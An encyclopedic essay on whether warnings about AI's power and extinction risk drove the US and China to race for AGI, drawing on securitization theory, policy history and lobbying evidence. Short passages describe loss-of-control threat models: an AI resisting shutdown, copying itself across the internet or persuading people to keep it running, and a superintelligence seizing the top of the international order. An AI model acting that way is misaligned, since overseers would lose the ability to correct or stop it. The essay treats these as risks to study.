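# Whether warnings about AI's power have pushed states to race for it

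## What the warnings say and what racing means

Since at least 2014, philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned that artificial intelligence may become powerful enough to endanger everyone. Over the same period, governments, above all those of the United States and China, have come to treat AI as something to compete over. Some critics argue that the warnings may have encouraged this competition, because officials who are told that a technology could decide the fate of the world may take that as a reason to build it first rather than to stop, as happened with the atomic bomb. Others think states compete over AI for their own reasons and would have done so without the warnings.

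The dispute is about cause and effect, and a good deal depends on what exactly the warnings contain and what counts as a race.

### Three claims in one warning

The power claim is that AI will give its owner great or decisive power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) identifies this passage as an open statement of the assumption behind the case for racing.

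The danger claim is that AI may cause catastrophe for everyone, including its owner. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a one-sentence statement signed by the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

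The rivalry claim is that a named rival is close to having the technology or is trying to get it first. Aschenbrenner makes this claim too when he writes that "China isn't at all out of the game yet." In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this line as part of a passage they think captures the essence of the argument for racing.

People can warn that AI is dangerous without claiming that it would make a state powerful. The extinction statement names no rival and promises nobody an advantage, and an AI could contribute to a catastrophe by helping somebody design a pathogen without being able to rule anything. But it is hard to warn that AI might take over without also describing something a defense ministry might want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead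 in superintelligence might put itself at the top of the international order, and that a superintelligence outside human control might take that place itself. The same capability lies behind both outcomes, since an AI that could overpower every rival government could presumably overpower its own government too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has one part on strategic competition and superweapons and another, a few pages later, on loss of control.

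### What the prize is supposed to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Some definitions are stricter; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do AI research would help build its own successor faster. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

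Loss of control means that an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The AI need not be malicious or conscious. As Rendall and colleagues explain the worry, a system with almost any goal would do worse at that goal if someone switched it off, so a capable enough system would have reason to prevent this. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

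The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition, which requires a lead large enough for "complete world domination." According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first state to gain such a lead could use threats or military action to shut down every other AI program for good. If that is right, coming second is worth very little, so the idea matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to hurry.

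AI might not confer such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman note that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, and James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to do so. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Another participant offered as a precedent Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men, and was told in reply that disease and local allies accounted for much of their success.

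States have different incentives to race for AGI and for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading the technology through its economy, and the country that does this best need not be the one that invented it. A government that believes in AGI but not in an intelligence explosion therefore has a weaker reason to be first than one that expects both.

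### Racing and restraint

In a race, each rival speeds up and accepts more risk because it fears the other will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor races to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. Such an actor would avoid rules that slow its own laboratories and look for ways to slow its competitor's. This definition excludes much of what newspapers call the AI race. A government that subsidizes AI to raise productivity isn't racing, however much it spends. A race also requires more than one state, although a single state that hurries may well start one.

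Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four beliefs behind the case for racing:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
4. Someone else is racing already, or is likely to.

The list includes the power claim and the rivalry claim but not the danger claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many proponents of racing accept the danger claim but expect engineers to solve the alignment problem, that is, to get AI systems to act as their users and designers intend. The two philosophers consider the power claim indispensable because, without a decisive advantage at the end, there is no finishing line and a country that falls behind can catch up later, as with GDP, which they say nobody is racing for.

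Restraint is a state's decision to ban, limit, delay or jointly control a technology it could pursue. So a country that cannot buy the chips to train large models is not showing restraint when it doesn't train them.

### Whose survival is at stake

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures, outside ordinary politics. *Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018) illustrates this with France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. President Hollande (the speaker) declared the country at war with the Islamic State group (the threat) in order to protect France (the thing to be protected). The French public (the audience) accepted this, and the government restricted normal liberties with border controls and a state of emergency (the exceptional measures). If the public had refused, theorists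 would call the declaration only a "securitising move." The theory concerns how a speaker persuades an audience to treat something as a threat, whether or not it is one.

For AI, the most important element is what is to be protected. In national securitization it is one nation, and in macrosecuritization it is something larger, here all of humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses this distinction to sort twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. It classes the 2023 extinction statement as macrosecuritization because the statement presents AI as a danger to humanity. It classes Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization because the essay presents the "free world," represented by the United States, as under threat from rivals such as China. Both texts are urgent and treat AI as enormously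 powerful, but a government that accepted the extinction statement would look for partners, whereas accepting Aschenbrenner's essay would lead it to seek an advantage over its rivals.

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, restate an old argument that the national version wins support more easily, because states readily cast one another as threats, whereas a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world struggles to find an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears later blamed this kind of rivalry for repeated failures to act on dangers to humanity. The two versions can also work together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-designed biological weapons as a threat to itself and makes its developers build in safeguards, which also protect everyone else.

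Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that the language of "security" developed alongside sovereign states and the Cold War, and they doubt that it can simply be extended to the whole planet. Someone who calls AI a threat to humanity may mean to invite cooperation and still provoke the us-and-them thinking of national defense. If so, part of the problem would lie in the language of emergency, regardless of what the speaker claims about AI's power.

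### From warning to race in five steps

The critics' argument amounts to a causal chain, and every link in it has to hold.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone issues a warning | A dated warning that includes the power claim | The acceleration was under way before the warning |
| Officials hear it | Briefings, citations, meetings with the people who gave it | No trace of it in records, speeches or memoirs |
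| They believe the power claim | Talk of dominance or decisive advantage, in private as well as in public | Officials treat AI as one more industry, or superintelligence as fantasy |
| They discount the danger claim or think it manageable | Loss of control goes unmentioned, or officials leave it to the engineers | Officials fear loss of control and act on the fear |
| They speed up | New money and computing power, or looser safety rules, with a rival as the stated reason | Plans that go nowhere, or policies that help the rival |

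Officials who hear a warning may not understand it as intended, because people can use the same word to mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster around "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, the closest terms were "robustness" and "reliability." In the Chinese documents, the closest term to *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was "stability." An official who responds to a warning about extinction by promising AI safety may therefore mean reliable products or a stable society.

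The critics' most demanding assumption, in the middle of the chain, is that officials believe the claims about AI's power but not those about its danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Officials who do that reject both claims, and the chain breaks at the third step. Selective belief is still plausible, because a hostile state with a new weapon is more familiar than a machine that escapes its makers. That doesn't show it has happened, but a record of officials who weighed both claims and accepted only one would settle the matter.

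Officials might also believe the danger claim in full and speed up anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. From outside, this race would look the same as one between governments that doubt the danger, but the remedy would differ. Better proof of the danger might change the minds of officials who doubt it, while those who have accepted it to avoid losing need some assurance about the rival.

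In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation is evidence about beliefs rather than action. Acceleration shows up in budgets, chips and rules, where the record is mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd for a state racing a rival. They also doubt that China is yet trying to reach superintelligence first.

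Even if all five steps occurred in order, the warning may not have caused the race. A striking new AI system may alarm researchers and excite ministries at the same time. People may issue warnings because they already see a race beginning, in which case the race caused the warning. Or the rivalry may be older than the warning. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to China in a report that they date to 2019, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. That date is four years before the extinction statement but five years after Bostrom's book, so the example doesn't rule out the influence of earlier warnings.

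Warnings can also vary in how much they influence states. In the strongest case, a warning is an attention hazard, meaning that it alerts officials to a dangerous option they had overlooked. In a weaker case, officials already wanted the technology, and the warning makes them want it sooner or gives them an argument for getting money from the treasury. In the weakest, lobbyists who favor a race for commercial reasons use the language of the warnings, but would have made their case in other terms without it. A timeline alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The most useful evidence would be private records in which officials give their reasons, and comparisons between governments that heard the same warning and responded differently.

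## The view that warnings about AI's power push states to race

People who blame warnings for the race mean different kinds of warnings. Some object to talk of a race that a rival is about to win decisively. Others object to talk of extinction, which they think makes the technology more attractive to governments. Either kind might make a government speed up, but evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other.

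### What the critics say

An earlier complaint was about describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the growing use of "race" language in military and wider discussions of AI. They considered the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, which might tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that they hoped would encourage collaboration. They objected to the claim of rivalry, but they didn't think rhetoric alone had created the competition. It also reflected "real shifts in strategy," they wrote, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published an anthology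 against the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition, with contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro.

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published about a month after the extinction statement of 2023, argued that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations," because each nation wants to control the machine and benefit from it. On this view, governments respond to the power that the warnings imply and pay little attention to the danger. The editorial added that the competition suits technology companies, since it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

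In the passage, the editors give no example of a government that sped up AI development because of warnings about doomsday. The only race they describe is in AI-powered military technology, which they say was already under way. Military leaders can want better drones without believing that AI will become all-powerful.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a fuller version in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He regards the prophecy of superintelligence as "a strategy for power." In his account, executives warn that the technology could end humanity, then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Each company points to competitors who would be less careful, including the Chinese. "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness," he writes. The belief that whoever builds AGI first will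 dominate for good makes racing between the United States and China "seem patriotic rather than reckless." The prophecy also helps bring itself about, because investors and researchers who expect AGI move toward it, leaving other kinds of AI research with less money and fewer researchers.

O'Sullivan devotes one paragraph to the rivalry between states and cites no official or document in it. He is much more specific about what governments did after hearing the warnings, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the parts of the European Union's AI Act that deal with systemic risks. He uses them to show that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from present harms such as workplace surveillance, and they may well show that. But all three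 are safety measures, which officials would probably not have produced if they had heard only that AI would make them powerful.

The same difficulty affects the argument of Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects." They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite the choice of Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable, but which the governor rejected. Any lock-in from these policies would be to a certain kind of regulation.

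Their American examples are closer to the subject but harder to follow. They say that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump shows existential-risk thinking meeting political power, and that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policy. But Andreessen opposes AI safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." That argument for racing relies on the power claim and the rivalry claim but doesn't need the danger claim.

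Most of the work by Bareis and colleagues is a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which can't show what officials did with those papers. The review does give the critics some support, because it found that almost none of the papers discussed the economic, material or political conditions in which AI develops, such as the contest over chips. If the review is right, most academics writing about catastrophe gave little thought to how a government with a rival might read their work.

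An article in Transformer has better evidence of how a message reached Washington, because it names speakers who were addressing officials. It describes a letter to Trump from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and reports that big technology companies were promoting the race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. It draws on research co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two who had worried about race rhetoric in 2018. But the companies' message was mostly the rivalry claim, and they had commercial reasons to promote it whether or not anyone had warned about extinction.

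The critics have shown that officials heard the warnings, and some have shown that officials acted. They haven't shown that a warning about danger made officials speed up. They may still be right, since a minister is unlikely to admit publicly that a warning of catastrophe made her want the technology. Their case then depends on whether a warning could plausibly have this effect, and they suggest several ways it could.

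### Telling an enemy where to look

Bostrom described an attention hazard in a 2011 paper on information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and limited time to explore them. A defender who publicly identifies the most harmful options does part of the attacker's search, even if every fact involved was already public. The better defenders are at finding their own weak points, the more their conclusions help an attacker.

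A well-known example is a memo about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later succeeded Osama bin Laden as leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, in April 1999. After the Taliban fell, the American reporter Alan Cullison obtained a computer in Kabul that contained the memo. Al-Zawahiri wrote of these weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them from common materials.

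This is unusually good evidence because it is a private document in which one leader gives another his reasons, with no public to impress. It also shows that the listener was drawn to one part of the warning, that the weapons were terrible and cheap.

The memo is weaker evidence that the warnings created the motive. Al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium earlier in the 1990s, so it already wanted to kill on a large scale, and the warnings suggested a method. That method proved harder than the warnings had implied. They led the group to spend effort and money, including on a laboratory near Kandahar to work on anthrax, but it is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

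This example is hard to apply to governments and AI. Al-Zawahiri said his group had overlooked biological weapons, but no large state has overlooked AI in the past decade. China had declared its AI ambitions before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, and companies advertise AI to everybody. A government might still have missed the narrower idea that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. If warnings about AI created an attention hazard for states, they did it by spreading that idea.

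The warnings also differ in content. Terrorists can learn from a warning that they might use anthrax that anthrax works. But a warning about loss of control implies that AI may not work for anyone, including its builder, so a ruler who believes all of it has no reason to hurry. The attention hazard therefore applies to states only if their rulers believe the part about AI's power and ignore the part about losing control.

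Warnings that AI can help people make biological weapons need no such step, because they describe a use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported documented cases of people using its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. In one case, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), the model supplied information because the research also had legitimate uses. A public report like this helps defenders, but a would-be attacker may also learn from it what is worth trying. That attacker is probably a small group or a weak state, though, and neither is going to race the United States to superintelligence.

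Even if warnings can do harm, a reply to the editorial in Nature gives a reason not to cut back on them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who have both directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, give the example of emergency rooms, which run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse than testing people who don't need it. They also cite the engineers who warned in 1986 that cold would make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, and whose managers overruled them.

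Price and Connelly do not respond to the editors' point about competition between nations, even though it weakens their analogy. An unnecessary heart test costs little and cannot cause a heart attack. A warning about AI that set off a race would make the catastrophe more likely, so false alarms would do harm too. But if the people who worry about loss of control stayed silent, companies would still tell officials that AI will bring dominance and that China is close behind, and officials would hear less about the reasons for caution.

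### Hearing half of it

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world." He added that this would not be optimal and that Russia would share the technology with everyone if it got there first, as the journalist Levine (2017) noted in the Axios article *Russia, AI, and the future of war*. The first remark rattled Musk and many others, while the second was "lost in the din." *AI power and British strategy*, a March 2024 report by the think tank Council on Geostrategy, still quoted the first remark when it urged Britain to help the West lead in AI.

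This is the sort of selective hearing the critics have in mind, although Putin's second remark was a reassurance rather than a warning. According to a study by Harvard's Belfer Center that Levine cites, listeners disregarded the reassurance because of Putin's recent record of shaking the foundations of the West. That was a sensible reason to doubt him.

Officials may treat the people who warn about AI in the same way. O'Sullivan complains that the loudest prophets of superintelligence, naming Altman and Musk, are the ones building it. A minister who hears a chief executive say that AI might kill everyone, then sees him raise billions of dollars to build it, can reasonably conclude that the executive believes more firmly in AI's power than in its danger. If officials did draw that conclusion, the companies' conduct pushed states to race. They might have taken the same warning quite differently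 from a scientist who had stopped building AI.

The power claim is also easier for a government to act on than the danger claim. An official who believes the power claim can fund a laboratory and will find plenty of people willing to run it, but one who believes the danger claim must persuade his own government, and then its rivals, to give something up.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that believing only the first claim would be a mistake. It starts from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. It concludes that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of loss of control, and of damage to liberal democracy at home. A government that accepts the assumptions but ignores the conclusion has misunderstood its own position. But governments can make this mistake,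 though the argument doesn't prove that any official has.

Some officials did hear the claim that AI is dangerous. Von der Leyen repeated the phrase about extinction, and Biden's order required companies to show that their largest models stayed within safety limits. Selective hearing therefore happens, at most, in some governments at some times. It may also begin after the race does. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would make robust public debate about the risks harder. In that case officials would hear less about the danger because they were racing, and someone looking back could easily mistake this effect of the race for its cause.

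### From humanity's problem to the rival's threat

A warning about AI's power can also turn into a call to lead in AI as people pass it on. The report by the Council on Geostrategy makes this shift in a few lines. It says that AI "in the wrong hands" can be a surveillance tool for dictators and can help terrorists who want biological weapons. It then says that, "faced with something so promising and so dangerous," Britain must make sure that it and the West lead, so that autocracies like China do not gain a significant advantage.

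The dangers in this passage all come from bad owners. If the problem is who controls AI, the natural remedy is to put better people in control, and a danger to everybody becomes a reason to beat China. Loss of control is harder to turn into a reason to race, since a machine that nobody can control is as bad in London as in Beijing. Someone has to add that the rival would be more careless. Aschenbrenner makes an argument of this kind for American leadership in his essay, and O'Sullivan sees the same claim in the reasoning of AI companies, which he paraphrases as "if we slow down, they'll build unaligned AGI first."

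This mechanism is the easiest to observe, because both versions of the threat can appear on a single page. It is less clear whether the danger contributes to the argument there. The British passage's conclusion would stand without the danger, since the economic opportunity and the rivalry with China are enough to support it. An author who wanted the West to lead anyway would have had good reason to mention the danger, because it makes the matter sound more urgent.

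Nathan Sears, the political scientist whose explanation for such failures was discussed earlier, made the most ambitious attempt to say when this conversion happens. He defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), who describe his wider work as ranging from nuclear war to engineered pathogens and "unaligned" AI. On 15 March 2023 he presented a paper in Montreal on why states fail to "securitize" existential threats to humanity. He died in a fire there the next day, at 35, as friends and colleagues record in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. *Nathan Sears*, a memorial essay, mentions that he had been planning a paper on AI and "the Tragedy of Great Power Politics," with two scenarios, one about superintelligence and the other about a doomsday machine.

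Sears asks why states have mostly not taken extraordinary measures against dangers that could kill all of them, even though they are supposed to care about survival above everything else. He argues that the outcome depends on relations among the great powers. When they have reached a consensus, a claim made on behalf of humanity can win support for exceptional measures. When they are rivals, each government worries more about what the others will do with the dangerous thing than about the thing itself, and national securitization prevails.

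A government warned about AI's power has understandable reasons to race rather than hold back. If it gives up a weapon that its rival secretly keeps, it may suffer for it within a few years, while the catastrophe that restraint would prevent may never come. It also answers to its own citizens and generals, but no comparable body can punish it on humanity's behalf for choosing wrongly.

Sears's scheme, however, risks renaming the failures it is meant to explain. "Macrosecuritization failure" is a label for the outcome, and "rivalry" can become one too if the only evidence that the great powers had reached a consensus is that they signed an agreement. The explanation would then be circular. The Biological Weapons Convention is a difficult case for the theory because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. Defenders can reply that relations between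 the two were improving at the time, but this answers the objection only if they measure the improvement by something other than arms agreements, such as trade, military alerts or each side's intelligence assessments of the other.

The theory can also be checked against the order of events. It implies that officials first take up the national version of a threat and then abandon joint control. If they abandon joint control for some other reason and only later start talking about the rival, the national version is an excuse. Historians can find out which came first, so the theory can explain something as long as its users establish the order in each case.

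Other scholars explain the same failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of the world rather than as emergencies. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, adds that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of "ontological security," a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how a dangerous technology gets adopted and then locked in, using the atomic bomb as its case, and gives weight to the benefits people expected from the bomb.

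These explanations lead to different advice about AI. If Sears is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would do more good than better warnings. If the problem is that officials come to see a threat as permanent, even friendly powers might do nothing, and a forecast that gives a date might help more than a summit. Identity matters most once a state has built its self-image around a weapon, which would be a reason to act before any state does the same with AI.

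Sears's account also supports the critics less than it seems to. They often cite the pull of national security as a reason to blame the warnings. But if rivalry determines how governments interpret a warning, the same words could lead to cooperation in one decade and a race in another, and rivalry deserves most of the blame. Hobson and Corry offer the critics better support, since they question the language of security itself. They were responding to a 2020 article in which Sears proposed treating threats to humanity as matters of security.

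### When the rival is listening

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* quotes Altman predicting that China, if it took the lead in AI, would force foreign companies to share user data and would develop new cyberweapons. The essay argues that such rhetoric and lobbying aim to galvanize the West but create "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition." An official in Beijing who reads that Americans must hurry to stay ahead of China has a reason to hurry too, whatever he thinks about superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If talk has the same effect, it could start a race before either side has spent anything.

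In September 2026 Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applied this reasoning to biological weapons. According to his article's headline, perception, rather than capability, may drive the risk. He points out that a state may not want such weapons, because they are slow and unpredictable. A state's interest in them depends on larger goals such as security or prestige, and therefore on what it thinks its rivals intend. It is hard to judge those intentions from laboratory equipment, since the same equipment is used for medicine and war.

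Paxton then writes that China can hear figures from Senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, call for keeping the American lead in AI and locking China out of the gains. It can also hear leading figures say that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and let suspicion in one area spill over into others. China may therefore see its exclusion as a threat, whatever reassurances the Americans offer, and might come to suspect the United States of wanting a bioweapon. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another and both end up arming.

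The belief that AI could end humankind makes being locked out of it look sinister. If China believed only that AI was useful, exclusion would be a trade dispute. A government that took the danger entirely seriously would feel more threatened by a rival who insisted on keeping the technology to itself, whereas most critics assume that governments race because they fail to take the danger seriously. This argument doesn't depend on selective hearing, and it doesn't describe an attention hazard, since officials in Beijing already know that biological weapons exist.

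Paxton writes about what China might conclude, and his argument is about interest in bioweapons rather than a race to superintelligence. Showing whether anyone in Beijing reasons this way would require Chinese assessments of American intentions. Paxton expects the suspicion to arise if the United States pursues superiority without comprehensive safeguards that China can recognize as such, so his argument leaves room for a remedy other than silence.

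## The view that states race for other reasons

Most American talk of an AI race with China predates the 2023 extinction statement. Transformer traces the fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019, Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The Biden administration announced sweeping limits on chip exports to China in October 2022, seven months before Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed the statement.

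People who think states race for reasons other than the warnings can begin their case with these dates. Bostrom's book predates all of them, but the most famous warning came too late to have started the rivalry.

### Growth, weapons and prestige

China has economic reasons to want AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing wants businesses to adopt AI so that the economy can stop depending on cheap exports. A government with that goal would spend money on AI even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

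A military motive is just as easy to find. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It later gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign that the government wants AI for military uses. An officer can want faster analysis of drone footage without expecting an intelligence explosion. But these sums are small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centers. If Washington has been racing to AGI, it has done so mainly by letting those companies proceed.

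Prestige is harder to document as a motive because officials seldom cite it. After the Chinese plan came out, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The comparison is apt in one way, since the United States did not expect going to the moon to give it control of the world.

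AlphaGo's victories may also have caught officials' attention. The Google DeepMind program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council's plan came out that July. A national champion's defeat was surely more vivid than a philosopher's book, but governments don't write national plans in two months, and the dates can't show what the drafters had in mind.

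ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a better test because both governments saw it at the same time. In Washington, according to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI, and policy circles adopted the ideas that it was close, would arrive suddenly and would give permanent dominance to whoever had it first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential advisers in Beijing still doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the government pushed adoption even harder when Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024.

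So the demonstration mattered, but it can't have been the whole cause. A chatbot gives an official no reason to think that the first country to build a much better one will dominate permanently. People who wrote about superintelligence had been discussing that idea for years, and ChatGPT seems to have led officials in Washington to listen to them. Resources might also explain the difference between Washington and Beijing, where officials may have heard the same ideas but decided that acting on them would be too expensive. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them.

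### Who says China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has gone further than he did in his 2018 paper with Cave. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in May 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of the story doesn't match how people in China describe the competition. Many of the people who tell the story stand to gain investment or looser rules. He does see a race to AGI among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States.

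He calls the Chinese competitor a fiction, but in other passages, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His evidence therefore bears on the rivalry claim but does not refute much of the power claim.

In April 2026 he followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how technology companies used the race story to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article in Transformer, based largely on the paper, compares what executives and investors said in public with the contracts, appointments and policies of the time.

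Companies have repeatedly cited competition with China when seeking government money for AI. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. Palantir, which supplies software to militaries, and Scale AI both pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI got a $249 million deal.

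Lu also finds that the last two administrations listened to different people. The apparent influences on Biden's policy included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the research organization RAND, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded both institutions. Jason Matheny, one of several officials whom WIRED connected with the export controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Trump's top AI appointees had ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel.

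This is good evidence about who had access and who profited, but weaker evidence about influence, because a company that lobbies for what an administration already wants will look successful. The 2017 official wasn't persuaded.

The material on Biden also supports the other side of the dispute. People from the circles that warned about superintelligence helped design a policy that Transformer attributes partly to the belief that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise lists, among the ideas behind the present struggle, the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI wins. So a study of commercial interests contains some of the best evidence that the power claim reached people who made policy. The Transformer article discloses that the outlet's main funder is Open Philanthropy under a new name, but that would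 give the outlet a reason to play down the connection rather than invent it.

Officials' own statements point to rivalry with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length a January 2025 account by two Axios reporters of their background conversations with Biden's top advisers. The advisers had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they were blunt that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch." The reporters don't list loss of control among the advisers' worries. Officials who brief journalists know that their words may be published, so this is weaker evidence than an internal memo would be. It still fits the idea that officials in Washington focused on what AI could gain them and on competition with China, and gave much less thought to the danger.

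### Race talk as an argument against rules

If companies spread the race story, they presumably wanted something from it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri thinks this included freedom from oversight. He calls the belief that a country must abandon safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". Legislators can ordinarily argue about whether a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but once they equate AI leadership with national survival, he writes, leniency becomes the only patriotic option.

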